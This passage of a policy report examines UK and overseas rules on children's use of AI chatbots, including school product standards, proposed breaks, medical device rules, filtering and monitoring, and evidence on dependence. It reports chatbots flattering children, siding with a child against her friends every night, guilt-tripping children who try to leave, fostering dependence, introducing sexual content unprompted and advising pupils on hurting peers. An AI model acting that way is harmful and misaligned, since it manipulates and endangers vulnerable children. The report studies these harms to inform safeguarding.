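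A government scheme would be more independent than a supplier's table about its own product, but the DfE isn't neutral. It wants schools to use AI, which Phillipson called potentially "the biggest boost for education in the last 500 years", and it would be certifying tools that help deliver that policy. Publishing the test methods and failures would make the scheme easier to trust. Even careful certification has limits. The UK Safer Internet Centre says its own accreditation for school filters is "not a guarantee" and that schools still have to test what they use.

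The department is still working out how to explain its rules. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*, produced with the department's help, invited people to design imaginary products that comply with the standards, break them or fall somewhere in between. The organisers wanted the examples to help the public take part in the consultation. Agreed examples could also give assessors something to compare a product with when they disagree, for instance about whether an AI tutor's name makes it seem human.

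### The threat model behind the standards

The standards treat the product as the source of harm, both through its replies and through its design, such as a lack of time limits. The harm can build up during ordinary use, without a malicious user or any illegal material. Those at risk are mainly pupils, and the supplier must prevent the harm even if another company trained the model. The designated safeguarding lead (DSL) deals with pupils the product flags as being in trouble.

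The standards come much closer to addressing behavioural failure than the Online Safety Act does, because a lawful reply can still break them. A school product that met them would not have kept taking the side of the girl who told a chatbot about a quarrel every night for a month. It would have ended long sessions and told the DSL about her repeated disclosures. But she could have had the same conversations with a companion app on her own phone, and its maker would not have had to follow any of these rules.

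## Chatbots as companions and confidants

The measures the UK government announced in June and July 2026 would apply to chatbots on a child's own phone. Ministers treated emotional dependence, as well as harmful messages, as a risk that companies should have to reduce. A child is emotionally dependent on a chatbot if she relies on it for comfort or company so much that it harms her or takes the place of other people.

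### How dependence became a policy concern

Snap named this risk in its 2023 assessment of My AI, and the Department for Education told suppliers in January 2026 to prevent it in school products. Neither step put a legal duty on the companion apps that children use at home. In March 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) opened a public consultation on children's lives online, which covered chatbots as well as social media.

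In June, the government published its first conclusions in *Growing up in the online world* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT wrote that emotionally manipulative design might be contributing to unhealthy attachment, and cited ParentsTogether Action's tests of Character.AI. Because adults posed as children, those tests could not show whether any child became dependent. At that stage the government promised rules only on sexual chatbots and said it was still considering other features.

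The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) went further a month later. Its July response, also titled *Growing up in the online world* (2026), called attachment to chatbots a "novel harm" and proposed compulsory breaks. The Royal College of Psychiatrists had said in the consultation that children may use systems that seem authoritative, relational or emotionally responsive. The Mental Health Foundation had argued that companies can design unlicensed chatbots to foster dependency, because companies profit when users return.

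### Telling dependence apart from heavy use

Dependence is easy to confuse with other things that parents and teachers notice. The table gives an example of each and a change that would be cause for concern.

| What an adult might notice | Example | A sign of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | A boy revises with a chatbot for three hours a night before his exams | The exams end, and he can't cut down even though he is losing sleep |
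| Loneliness | A girl at a new school talks to a chatbot at lunchtime | She turns down an invitation so that she can keep talking to it |
| Attachment to fiction | A fan cries when a favourite character dies | He can't calm down without the chatbot that plays the character |

Hours of use are therefore a poor test of dependence. A girl who talks to a chatbot for 20 minutes a day may be dependent if she no longer makes any decision without it, while the boy with exams probably isn't.

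A child's loneliness may come before dependence on a chatbot or result from it. A lonely child has more reason to use a chatbot, and a child who spends her evenings with one may lose touch with her friends. An adult who knows only that a child is lonely and uses a chatbot a lot can't tell which happened first.

Children have long been fond of fictional characters, and *Children of the Digital Age* points out that a child can enjoy a fictional conversation without becoming attached. Unlike a novel, a chatbot replies to the child. It can remember her quarrels, adapt to her mood and ask her to come back, and the conversation has no fixed end. These differences make dependence more plausible but don't prove that it is common.

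### Limits on sexual chatbots

Under the government's June proposals, companies would have to keep under-18s off any chatbot service whose main purpose is to provide sexual relationships. Anyone could still use a general assistant, such as ChatGPT, but would have to prove they were over 18 to use features that enable sexually explicit interaction.

In the consultation, the NSPCC submitted an account based on a 13-year-old girl who had contacted Childline. She said that characters in an AI app sometimes became sexual, and that roleplay felt more real than the explicit material she had seen elsewhere online. The Internet Watch Foundation compared the way chatbots steer children towards sex to grooming.

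Both parts of the proposal leave difficult cases. A "boyfriend" character that tells a 14-year-old every night that it misses her, but never mentions sex, might remain available to her. A company can easily put a general assistant's "adult mode" behind an age check, but sexual roleplay that develops in the ordinary version is harder to restrict because there is no separate feature to lock. The company would have to train the ordinary version to refuse, then test whether it still refused late in a long conversation.

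### Mandatory breaks

Chatbots would also have to introduce regular breaks for every user under 18. The government has not decided how long or frequent the breaks should be. It will consult experts, including a panel on digital safety chaired by Professor Russell Viner.

DSIT was stricter about chatbot breaks than about social media. It plans to block 16- and 17-year-olds from social media between midnight and 6am by default, but they will be able to switch the restriction off. It did not describe a way to switch off the chatbot breaks.

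To give breaks only to children, a company has to know which users are children. The government doesn't intend to require age checks on general assistants, so companies would have to estimate users' ages from their behaviour, rely on the ages users give, or interrupt adults too. The regulations will need to settle which approach companies should take.

The government has some evidence on time limits, though it concerns social media. It asked about 300 teenagers to try one of three restrictions, or none, for four weeks. Those with a 9pm to 7am curfew had more time to sleep, and many families found that it became routine within a week or two. But the curfew had little effect on their daytime use. A chatbot break might likewise help a child get to bed without making her less reliant on the chatbot during the day.

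Breaks could also come at the wrong moment. If a girl tells a chatbot late at night that she wants to hurt herself, a timer that ends the conversation could leave her with no one to talk to. A sensible rule would require the chatbot to direct her to a person or a crisis line before ending the conversation.

### Mental health advice and the business exemption

The July response also promised action on chatbots that give children harmful, inaccurate or unverified mental health advice. Ministers will consider banning children from particular services if other regulation and safety measures are not enough. DSIT did not name a service or say what evidence would lead to a ban.

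The government will exempt chatbots that are "typically used in business or customer service settings". That makes sense for a chatbot that tracks parcels, since few children will confide in it. But many companies sell the same general assistant to offices and to the public. If the regulations exempt that assistant because most of its users are at work, a child who talks to it at home will lose the protection. Exempting only the version that a business controls would be safer.

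### What people told the consultation

The consultation and accompanying surveys drew 116,211 responses, including more than 54,000 from parents and 14,000 from children. The table shows the main results on chatbots.

| View | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should restrict some chatbot features | Parents | 95% |
| Companies should restrict some chatbot features | Aged 16 to 21 | 74% |
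| Chatbots that mimic friendship carry particular risks | Full consultation | 80% |
| Chatbots that mimic friendship carry particular risks | Aged 16 to 21 | 68% |
| There should be restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations | Aged 16 to 21 | 59% |
| Young people see chatbots as a source of emotional or mental health support | Aged 16 to 21 | 18% |

These results show strong support for some kind of rule among people who chose to take part, but they cannot be generalised to the whole population because people with strong views are more likely to respond. The government also surveyed a nationally representative panel, but it attributed these chatbot figures to the open consultation.

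DSIT sometimes calls the younger respondents "children", but they were aged 16 to 21, so the group includes many adults and leaves out the 13-year-olds ministers are most concerned about. The 18% figure measures what respondents believed about young people in general, not how many use chatbots for support.

Respondents also saw benefits in chatbots, with parents and young people ranking help with finding information and support for learning highest. Amelia, a 15-year-old with dyslexia, told the National Youth Agency that without a chatbot she would struggle and probably lose self-esteem. A rule that made her chatbot much worse at explaining schoolwork would take away help she relies on.

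### Whether the rules are in force

None of these measures is law yet. The government plans to use its power under section 214A of the Online Safety Act to restrict children's access to internet services, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. The first regulations will cover the ban on social media for under-16s. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026), updated on 18 September, still described them as due by the end of the year.

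By early December ministers had apparently laid no regulations on chatbots. DSIT promised further regulations within 12 months in June, then within a year of its new response in July, so the chatbot rules may not reach Parliament until the summer of 2027. Section 216A, the separate power over AI services, covers illegal content and would not allow ministers to require breaks in a lawful conversation.

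### When a chatbot is a medical device

Some chatbots already come under separate rules for medical devices. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates these devices in the UK, and they can include software. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the MHRA's remit includes chatbots that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition.

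The claim matters because the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 define a device largely by the purpose its manufacturer intends, which the regulator can judge from labels, instructions and advertising. Suppose that a 15-year-old has panic attacks and tries three chatbots:

- An app advertised as a treatment for anxiety in teenagers is probably a medical device. Its maker needs evidence that it is safe and works as intended before putting it on the market.
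- A companion app that promises "a friend who helps you feel calmer" is harder to place. The MHRA would need to look at the rest of its advertising and at what the app does.
- A general assistant that talks her through breathing exercises is probably not a device, because its developer offers it for almost any task and makes no claim to treat panic attacks.

Chatbots marketed with different claims might give a child the same advice. Because the rules depend on those claims, a company can reduce its duties by claiming less, even if children still use its chatbot as a therapist. The rules do work well against apps that make false promises, because a frightened parent may rely on the word "treatment".

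The government has said it will work with the MHRA and the Department of Health and Social Care to assess how well this system works. The MHRA is also reviewing the regulation of AI in healthcare. The assessment and the review may not extend the device rules to general assistants, so the proposed action on mental health advice has to cover what those rules leave out.

### Ofcom's paper on artificial intimacy

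On 24 November 2026 Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy*, a discussion paper on how people in the UK use AI companions and what this could mean for online safety. It is part of a series in which Ofcom explores new uses of AI and the risks that may follow. The papers don't place duties on companies.

*Children of the Digital Age* describes a child who repeatedly asks a chatbot to settle disagreements with her friends and comes to rely on it instead of talking to them. The paper uses this example to illustrate its concern with how conversations develop.

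*Children of the Digital Age* concludes that companies should test chatbots in long conversations to check whether they recognise repeated requests for reassurance and encourage the child to seek human support. Blocking particular words would not achieve this. The paper is evidence that Ofcom has noticed the problem, but Ofcom can't use the Online Safety Act to impose such a test on a closed companion app. Ministers and Parliament would have to give it the power to respond.

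### Definitions in California and Australia

Any rule about companion chatbots has to define them, and a product's name is not a reliable test. The Autonomy Institute's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) notes that the UK government planned to pilot a "GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion", which would presumably help people use public services rather than relieve loneliness.

California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot broadly as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The law excludes chatbots used only for customer service, business operations and similar tasks, as well as some video-game characters and voice assistants.

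Companies covered by SB 243 must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue, which UK families could not do under the government's proposals as described so far.

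Australia relies on codes that industry bodies drafted and eSafety, the online-safety regulator, registered in September 2025. The codes covering AI companions took effect in March 2026. They mainly require companies to keep children away from restricted material, such as pornography and content that encourages self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. eSafety itself distinguishes companions from assistants by how companies present them.

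Suppose a lonely 12-year-old uses a general assistant for homework. The assistant remembers their earlier conversations, and after a few weeks she tells it about her day, asks it whether other people like her and says goodnight to it. The table compares this assistant with a tutor that answers only maths questions and keeps no memory of her.

| Approach | General assistant used as a friend | Maths-only tutor |
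|---|---|---|
| California | Probably a companion, because it can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Probably not |
| Australia | Presented as an assistant, though the codes may still restrict what material it gives her | Presented as an assistant, with little chance of producing restricted material |
| UK proposals | Probably needs breaks, unless the business exemption applies | Depends on the final definition of a chatbot |

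California's approach handles this case best. Its definition depends on what the system can do, so the company can't avoid it by calling its product a study aid. The exclusion for productivity tools doesn't apply either, because it covers only chatbots used solely for such purposes, and this girl also uses hers for companionship.

The Californian definition is so broad that almost any capable assistant with a memory could meet it, including one that nearly everyone uses for work. This is tolerable because many of SB 243's duties are modest. A reminder every three hours would hardly inconvenience an adult, but it might also do little for the girl, who could chat for two hours every night without seeing one.

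The Australian codes could stop the assistant from giving her dangerous advice about food. They would do less about the friendship, because a message in which the assistant says it enjoys her company isn't restricted material.

### Evidence on dependence and benefit

Surveys show that many teenagers use chatbots for personal conversation. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* cites Robb and Mann's *Talk, trust, and trade-offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 for the charity Common Sense Media. The survey found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. About a third of those users had discussed something serious with one instead of a person, but most still spent more time with friends than with chatbots.

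In the UK, the Autonomy Institute reports that one in ten young people have had intimate or sexual interactions with AI companions. This figure supports the concern about sexual chatbots, but it doesn't show how many of these young people became dependent or came to harm.

Surveys of this kind collect answers at a single point in time, so they can't distinguish children who became lonely through using a chatbot from those who used one because they were lonely. Records of real conversations can also be incomplete. *Children of the Digital Age* describes a review of young people's chatbot use in which the researchers could see what users typed but not the replies. They could have seen a child ask for reassurance every night, but not whether the chatbot encouraged her to call a friend.

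The most informative experiment so far involved adults. In 2025 Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, either by text or with one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day tended to end the study lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But the amount of use was not randomly assigned. Participants chose how much to use it beyond a short daily minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round.

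There is similar evidence for benefits. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, and 3%, or about 30 people, said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. However, all the respondents were adults who had chosen to use the app. The survey also had no comparison group and could not include people who had quit because the app made them feel worse.

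The Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge (2025) argues that the qualities that make companion chatbots comforting, such as constant availability and perfect recall, also make dependence more likely. This plausibly explains why studies find both comfort and harm. A chatbot could help a girl through her first month at a new school but hold her back in her sixth, and a survey in either month would miss the other effect.

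*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025), which is about one-sided relationships with AI, recommends that the UK's AI Security Institute follow users over time through interviews, surveys, donated conversations and experiments. It also recommends asking the companies behind general assistants what percentage of their use involves such relationships. Without those figures, a regulator can't tell whether companion apps or general assistants account for more of the problem.

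*AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) describes a report that grew out of a November 2025 workshop that Stanford organised with the AI developer Anthropic. The workshop brought together academics, charities and staff from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI. The page presents the report as an early attempt to understand a technology that is developing faster than the research on it. Company staff know things that outsiders don't, but they also have a commercial interest in how governments define dependence.

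The evidence justifies concern and further study, but it is not yet enough to reliably estimate how many British children are dependent on chatbots. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described the evidence on children's development and critical thinking as inconclusive.

### Features, bans or leaving assistants alone

Those who want to regulate features argue that the same design can cause harm under any label. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services concluded that distinguishing AI companions from other chatbots that people use for companionship isn't meaningful for policy purposes. It attributed the risks to language models and to design features such as sycophancy. A rule against sycophancy or against guilt-tripping a child who tries to leave would apply to both a companion app and a homework assistant. Later experiments show that researchers can at least test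 for these tactics.

Chatbot features are hard to regulate one at a time because the same feature can help or harm a child. Memory lets a chatbot recall that a pupil struggles with fractions, and also that she quarrelled with her best friend. Warmth may encourage her to rely on the chatbot or to follow its advice to talk to her mother. Banning either feature outright would make the helpful uses worse. Lawmakers would do better to prohibit particular behaviour, such as a chatbot discouraging a child from seeing other people, and require companies to test for it.

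The Autonomy Institute wants regulators to ban sexualised companions for minors and manipulative design features. Parents can understand a ban, and it doesn't require a regulator to decide how much affection is too much. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), published by the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends age verification and limits on sexualised and emotionally manipulative interactions with minors. BEUC wants companies to build these protections into the product instead of relying on disclaimers.

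The case for a ban is strong for sexual chatbots, because a child loses little without access to a service designed for adults' sexual relationships. The case is weaker for chatbots used for ordinary companionship. *Intimate functionality* (McStay, 2026) argues that the UK is preparing to regulate as though the danger were romance, when teenagers mostly turn to ChatGPT and treat it as a confidant. If this is right, a ban on romantic companions would not affect most of these conversations.

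Some children would also get round an age limit. In an Internet Matters survey cited by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 32% of children said they had bypassed an age check, most often by entering a false date of birth. Stronger checks would stop that method, but a child could still borrow an account or confide in an assistant with no age limit.

A complete ban could also remove support from children who have little else. The Bennett School reports that 16,522 people had been waiting more than 18 months for NHS mental health treatment, compared with 2,059 waiting that long for planned physical care. According to the school, the UK Council for Psychotherapy has argued that governments should invest in public AI companions to relieve the pressure. Long waits make help from a chatbot more attractive, but that help may still be unsafe for a 13-year-old.

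Far more children use chatbots for schoolwork than for company, so a government might reasonably hesitate to restrict general assistants and interrupt every pupil's revision for the sake of a minority. It might also worry that strict rules would lead companies to withdraw their assistants from under-18s, which would hurt pupils like Amelia.

But that minority uses the same products as everyone else, so regulators can't protect it by regulating only companion apps. The better answer is to keep the duties on general assistants light until a user shows signs of distress. A pupil revising for an exam would notice little, but if a user repeatedly asked for reassurance at night, the chatbot could suggest a break and a person to talk to. Companies would have to look for signs of distress in private conversations, which would raise some of the same privacy problems as school products.

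Parliament could also give companies a general duty of care towards people who confide in their chatbots. That would cover tactics that nobody has yet thought to list. But it would be vaguer than a list, so companies would need guidance, and probably some court cases, to learn what it required.

### The company as designer of a relationship

Under this classification, the harm comes from a company that builds a chatbot able to sustain a relationship, whether or not the company intended children to use it that way. The harm occurs through repeated conversations, which are often lawful and pleasant. Any child may be affected, but those with few other people to turn to are probably at greater risk. The government expects the company to prevent the harm through age checks, safer features and breaks. Regulators enforce the rules, and parents receive advice on talking to their children about AI.

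This threat model is the first in UK policy to treat ordinary conversation at home as something a company may have to limit. Such limits are difficult to enforce because the harm often occurs outside the conversation. The company can count a girl's messages, but it can't see that she missed a friend's birthday party. Her parents and teachers might notice her absence but may not know about the messages.

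The proposed breaks address only what the company can measure. The girl whose chatbot took her side against her friends every night for a month could take a ten-minute break whenever it told her to, and the chatbot could go on agreeing with her when she came back.

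## How schools and their advisers apply these categories

Schools apply national guidance through their written policies, staff training and computer software. The Department for Education (DfE) now treats some conversations with AI as a contact risk, but much of the software schools buy still looks for harmful material. Some advisers describe how chatbots behave towards children, while others focus on what people can make with AI.

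### From national guidance to a school's policy

In the 2026 edition of Keeping Children Safe in Education (KCSIE), the DfE says that considering the four Cs will give schools the basis of an effective online safety policy. Schools can start from SWGfL's policy templates, which have been updated, along with its self-review tool, 360safe, to reflect the new edition and developments in AI. The Key's *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots* (2026) offers factsheets for staff and parents, on a page that advertises "4,000 schools and counting".

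Schools can pick up an idea from ready-made text before the government adopts it. Hook Junior School's *AI chatbots* and a notice from Medina College both tell parents that around two-thirds of children aged 9 to 17 use chatbots. They divide chatbots into the same three types with the same examples, so they probably share a template. Both warn that a child's use of a chatbot may be a sign of a wider problem. Medina College lists emotional dependency first among the risks, but the government's KCSIE guidance does not mention dependency in its chapter on online safety.

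The DfE's training materials have changed more than KCSIE has. The 2025 version, *Developing the safe use of AI in education*, warned that realistic chatbots can be almost impossible to tell apart from real people. Stone King's *Cognitive offloading and AI emotional attachments* reports that the updated materials also cover pupils who rely on AI instead of developing their own knowledge. According to HCR Law's *Keeping children safe in the age of AI*, the DfE now expects school policies to address emotional dependency on AI tools.

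But KCSIE only refers schools to this training, so many teachers may never see it. In the Department for Education's *School college voice December 2025* survey, just over half of the school leaders who knew something about the department's AI resources had used them.

### What the software does when a pupil opens a chatbot

Under the Department for Education's *Filtering and monitoring* standard, filtering is preventative and monitoring is reactive, so monitoring software blocks nothing. Suppose a 14-year-old opens a chatbot on a school laptop. In a well-equipped school, the software works roughly like this:

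1. The filter checks the site's name against its lists. The school may have blocked all chatbots or allowed only those it has approved.
2. If the site is allowed, the filter may try to read the conversation. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so it can do this only if the school has set up the laptop to let the filter decrypt it. Otherwise it can see which site the pupil is using but not what she or the chatbot writes.
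3. Monitoring software on the laptop looks for keywords and other signs of risk, and sends an alert if it finds one.
4. A member of staff or a moderator employed by the supplier reads the alert and decides how urgent it is.

The DfE expects schools to receive monitoring reports at least weekly, and immediate reports of high-risk incidents.

Suppliers advertise products that filter and monitor students' use of chatbots. Smoothwall's *Making AI safer for students* promises "100% real-time protection" against harmful AI-generated content, along with software that analyses keystrokes inside chatbots and round-the-clock human moderation. The promise may mean that the filter always works in real time, rather than that it catches everything. The Department for Education warns that no filter can be completely effective.

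### What the software misses

Keystroke monitoring records only what a pupil types. If she asks a chatbot "should I tell my mum?", staff also need to see its answer to judge the risk. Some monitoring systems can capture the answer by decrypting the traffic or recording the screen, but a school has to check whether its own system does.

Keyword alerts are also poorly suited to detecting harm that builds up slowly. A girl who complains to a chatbot about her friends every night may never use a word on the list, and the chatbot's replies may all be polite. Monitoring could still show that she uses it far more than her classmates do, which might prompt staff to ask how she is.

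A longer keyword list would catch more cases but produce more false alarms. Durbridge and Wilson (2026), in *Schools as guardians of the digital playground*, imagine a child who searches for information about suicide on a school device. The filter flags the search, but the alert is lost among thousands of similar ones because the whole year group is studying *Romeo and Juliet*. They contrast this with a school whose software checks the search against the school's existing records of the child's vulnerability. That would help staff prioritise alerts, but the software would need access to some of the school's most sensitive records.

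Personal phones are the largest gap. The DfE expects schools to filter the internet connection they provide to phones and other personal devices, but schools can't normally decrypt those devices' traffic. If a pupil switches to mobile data, the school's filter has no effect. Schools can sometimes install monitoring software on personal devices, but the UK Safer Internet Centre's *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools* (2026) warns of "considerable privacy concerns" and tells schools to check whether such software keeps working outside school hours.

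KCSIE now says that schools should be free of mobile phones by default. This limits pupils' phone use during the school day but not in the evening, when many of the most personal conversations are likely to take place. But the DfE expects the filter on a school laptop to keep working when a pupil takes the laptop home.

### The 2026 definitions of appropriate filtering and monitoring

KCSIE requires "appropriate" systems and refers schools to the UK Safer Internet Centre, a partnership that includes SWGfL, for guidance on what that means. The centre published new definitions in May 2026. In the UK Safer Internet Centre's *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026), the main technical demands are that a filter should:

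- analyse the meaning and context of a page, including text that appears while the pupil is using it;
- work on mobile devices and in apps as well as in a web browser;
- deal with tools that pupils use to get round it;
- reliably prevent access to harmful material that generative AI produces.

Suppliers also have to disclose what their products can't do, such as read encrypted traffic. A school that knows its filter can't read chatbot replies can then block the chatbot, supervise its use or choose another filter.

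The centre lists the material that filters and monitoring systems should deal with. It covers illegal content, such as child sexual abuse and terrorism, and other harmful or inappropriate content, such as pornography, gambling, misinformation and encouragement to self-harm. The entry closest to describing a manipulative chatbot's behaviour is "controlling or coercive behaviour", which the centre describes as an attempt to control another person, often in a domestic setting. The list does not include emotional dependence or flattery, though the centre says its list for filters is not exhaustive.

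This does not match the DfE's own standard, under which monitoring should alert staff to behaviour associated with all four Cs. These now include harmful contact with AI. A supplier that built its alerts around the centre's list could therefore meet the definition and still miss most harmful conversations with chatbots. The centre published its list before the new edition of KCSIE took effect, so it could correct the mismatch in its next update.

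Schools also rely on suppliers to assess their own products. The UK Safer Internet Centre publishes forms on which each company rates its system against the definitions. Smoothwall (2026) dated its assessment 11 March, two months before the new monitoring definition appeared. The centre also runs an accreditation scheme, which its *Appropriate filtering* page describes as a way to validate how suppliers' systems perform. Accreditation deserves more weight than a supplier's own form.

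Blocking every chatbot is the simplest way to avoid these problems, but it has drawbacks. The centre cites a 2010 finding by Ofsted, the schools inspectorate for England, that pupils in schools with "locked down" systems knew less about staying safe online than pupils in schools with "managed" ones. The finding is old and doesn't prove that the systems caused the difference. It is still a reasonable warning, because pupils who have never discussed chatbots with a teacher can use them on their phones after school.

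### The yearly review and its record

Under KCSIE 2026, governing bodies should make sure someone reviews the school's filtering and monitoring at least once every academic year. The senior leadership team member responsible for these systems carries out the review, with support from the designated safeguarding lead (DSL) and IT staff. They should check that filtering works on every internet-connected device in all relevant locations, and record the checks.

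SWGfL calls the review and the record requirements. In KCSIE, however, the DfE uses "should", its word for advice, and not "must".

The Department for Education says the record should show who made each check, when, what they tested and what happened as a result. The wider review should cover how pupils and staff use generative AI, and whether the school's systems can handle text that a model produces in real time. Schools should also carry out a review when they introduce a new AI tool or after a major software update, but a chatbot's underlying model could easily change without prompting a review.

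A school could complete its filter checks without testing a chatbot. The DfE suggests using a tool such as SWGfL's to confirm that the filter blocks child abuse material, terrorist content and adult content. These tests are essential, but they won't show whether anyone would learn that a pupil had confided in an AI tutor. A DSL could add a short test by logging in to a pupil account, typing a prepared message about self-harm into the approved chatbot, and timing how long an alert takes to arrive. The DSL should record both the alert and the chatbot's reply.

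### What advisers say about chatbots

LGfL provides technology and safeguarding support to schools. Its *Artificial Friends, Real Risks* gives one of the fullest accounts of how chatbots behave. It begins with emotional manipulation, warning that some companions make children feel guilty for not engaging, and that a companion that never argues or judges may lead a child to withdraw from other people.

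LGfL overstates the case when it advises schools to teach pupils that chatbots are agreeable "purely to keep users engaged". Companies may want engagement, but training can also produce sycophancy that nobody planned. A pupil who believes that flattery always has a commercial motive may trust a flattering chatbot from a charity or a school.

LGfL also advises pupils that they can ask AI about homework, but should take questions about their bodies, mental health, relationships or a personal crisis to a trusted adult or a helpline such as Childline. The rule is simple enough for a child to remember late at night, when no filter or teacher is available.

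SWGfL's summary of KCSIE is shorter and focuses more on output. It lists inappropriate AI-generated content first, then unsupervised interactions with AI and data protection. Becci Peters, writing for Computing at School, puts unsafe advice from chatbots fifth in a list of seven risks, after misinformation, deepfakes, sexual images and bullying. She puts over-reliance last and describes it as not questioning whether answers are accurate, which leaves out children who rely on a chatbot for comfort.

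The Welsh Government's guidance, developed with the UK Safer Internet Centre, covers chatbots after deepfakes, misinformation and scams. It mentions persuasive design and notes that children are more likely than adults to treat chatbots as human. *AI*, by the Welsh schools inspectorate Estyn, argues that many AI risks apply equally to other technologies and that AI tools should fit within existing safeguarding frameworks. With this approach, schools don't have to build a separate system for every new product. But Estyn's list of shared risks, which runs from misinformation to harmful peer interactions, has no clear place for risks that come from the model's own tendencies.

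The NSPCC describes the problem differently to parents and to government. It emphasises to parents that children may not be sure what is real, who they are talking to or how AI works. In its statement to government, the NSPCC (2025) called for a duty of care on companies that develop generative AI, which could cover a model's behaviour. A member of its youth panel suggested in the same statement that many problems could be solved if companies gave AI only filtered, correct information. This would reduce false answers, but a model given only correct information could still tell a lonely child whatever she wanted to hear.

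Internet Matters' 2025 report, which warns about inaccurate replies and human-like chatbots, has influenced several of these advisers. Tes' *Pupils are confiding in AI chatbots* (2025), by Michael Green of the University of Greenwich, uses the report's findings to suggest warning signs for DSLs, such as a pupil calling a chatbot a friend, withdrawing from other pupils or starting to use oddly polished, "bot-like" language. Green says that none of these signs proves harm. The language is the least reliable, because a pupil may have picked it up from using a chatbot for essays. A teacher can notice these signs wherever the conversations took place, which is an advantage over software.

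Training firms and consultants have raised similar concerns. One Education's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots Instead of Trusted Adults* is about vulnerable children who take their worries to AI. In CPOMS's *Is Your School's Online Safety Policy Fit for AI?*, Lucie Welch, an adviser at Services for Education and former DSL with 15 years in primary schools, says many policies still deal with the risks of five years ago, such as sharing passwords. CPOMS adds that most schools have no agreed way to help a pupil who is upset by an exchange with an AI "friend".

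| Adviser | Risks, in the adviser's order | Main focus |
|---|---|---|
| LGfL | Emotional manipulation, misinformation, sexual content, harmful advice, identity confusion | The model's behaviour and its output |
| SWGfL | Inappropriate content, unsupervised interactions, data protection | Output |
| Peters | Misinformation, deepfakes, sexual images, bullying, unsafe chatbot advice, grooming, over-reliance | Output and misuse by people |
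| Welsh Government, on chatbots | Inappropriate content, misinformation, less face-to-face contact, privacy | Output and effects on the child |
| NSPCC, for parents | What is real, who the child is talking to, how AI works | The child's understanding |
| CPOMS | AI-generated images, generative tools, companion chatbots, radicalisation and misinformation | Output, with some attention to attachment |

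The order in which an adviser lists risks can affect what schools do, because a trainer with 20 minutes may cover only the first few. The order doesn't prove how seriously the adviser takes each risk.

### Advice from organisations that sell products

Several of these advisers have a commercial interest. CPOMS sells record-keeping software, and Computing at School promotes its own training and lesson packs alongside Peters's advice. SWGfL wrote the filtering definition, provides the tool for testing filters, publishes policy templates and advertises safeguarding products. Having one experienced charity do so much keeps the advice consistent, but if SWGfL overlooks a risk in the definition, it may overlook it in the templates too.

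Suppliers can also see activity on pupils' devices that others can't. Senso's *Students are turning to AI for social interaction and connection* (2025) reports that the company's monitoring staff saw many chatbots quickly join in sexualised conversations, "sometimes without prompt", and saw pupils often ask ChatGPT for diet and exercise plans to lose weight fast. The first observation concerns the model's behaviour, because the chatbots sometimes introduced sex without being asked. LGfL, which uses Senso's monitoring, has also seen chatbots advise pupils on how to hurt their peers physically and emotionally.

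This evidence is valuable because it comes from real pupils, but Senso does not say how many pupils it monitors or how many of their conversations became sexual. Its staff mostly see activity that the software has already flagged, and the company uses the account to promote its monitoring service. Senso could make the evidence far more useful by publishing totals and letting independent researchers check a sample.

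Advisers sometimes describe official guidance inaccurately. Before the final edition of KCSIE was published, CPOMS told schools that the 2026 draft made AI risk assessment "an explicit expectation". The final edition's chapter on online safety says only that schools should consider a yearly risk assessment of online safety in general, though the DfE's separate standard tells schools to assess the risks of any AI tools they introduce. A DSL can avoid most such errors by checking KCSIE's wording before changing a policy.

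Even so, the advisers have been useful. Green and Senso wrote about pupils confiding in chatbots in autumn 2025, almost a year before AI appeared in KCSIE's contact category. LGfL also told schools that few if any companion chatbots would meet the DfE's product standards, though it had no obvious commercial reason to say so.

### What surveys show about practice

Many schools have not yet put these categories into a written policy. In the National Education Union's *State of education* survey of February 2026, which covered more than 9,000 teachers in English state schools, 49% said their school had no AI policy for staff or pupils, and 66% said it had none specifically for pupils, the same proportion as a year earlier. The union describes the first figure as half of schools, but it is a share of teachers, some of whom may not know whether their school has a policy. The survey also predates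 KCSIE 2026.

The Department for Education's December 2025 survey suggests that schools have concentrated on work and cheating. The table shows teachers' answers.

| What teachers reported | Primary | Secondary |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils may not use generative AI in the work they are set | 72% | 71% |
| Pupils have received guidance on using AI safely and effectively | 28% | 43% |
| They have explained the risks of plagiarism with AI | 12% | 61% |
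| They have discussed the benefits and risks of AI with pupils | 31% | 50% |

Thirty-four per cent of secondary teachers did not know whether pupils had received guidance. A rule against using AI for schoolwork may be sensible, but most secondary-age pupils use chatbots anyway, according to Ofcom's figures. A pupil who knows only that AI is against the rules may hesitate to tell a teacher that a chatbot has upset her.

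In *Insights from early adopters of artificial intelligence in schools*, the English inspectorate Ofsted examined how schools and colleges were introducing AI for purposes such as planning lessons and reducing workload. Its Welsh counterpart, Estyn, says it will continue to evaluate what pupils know about staying safe online. Neither approach would show the public how often schools deal with harm from a chatbot conversation.

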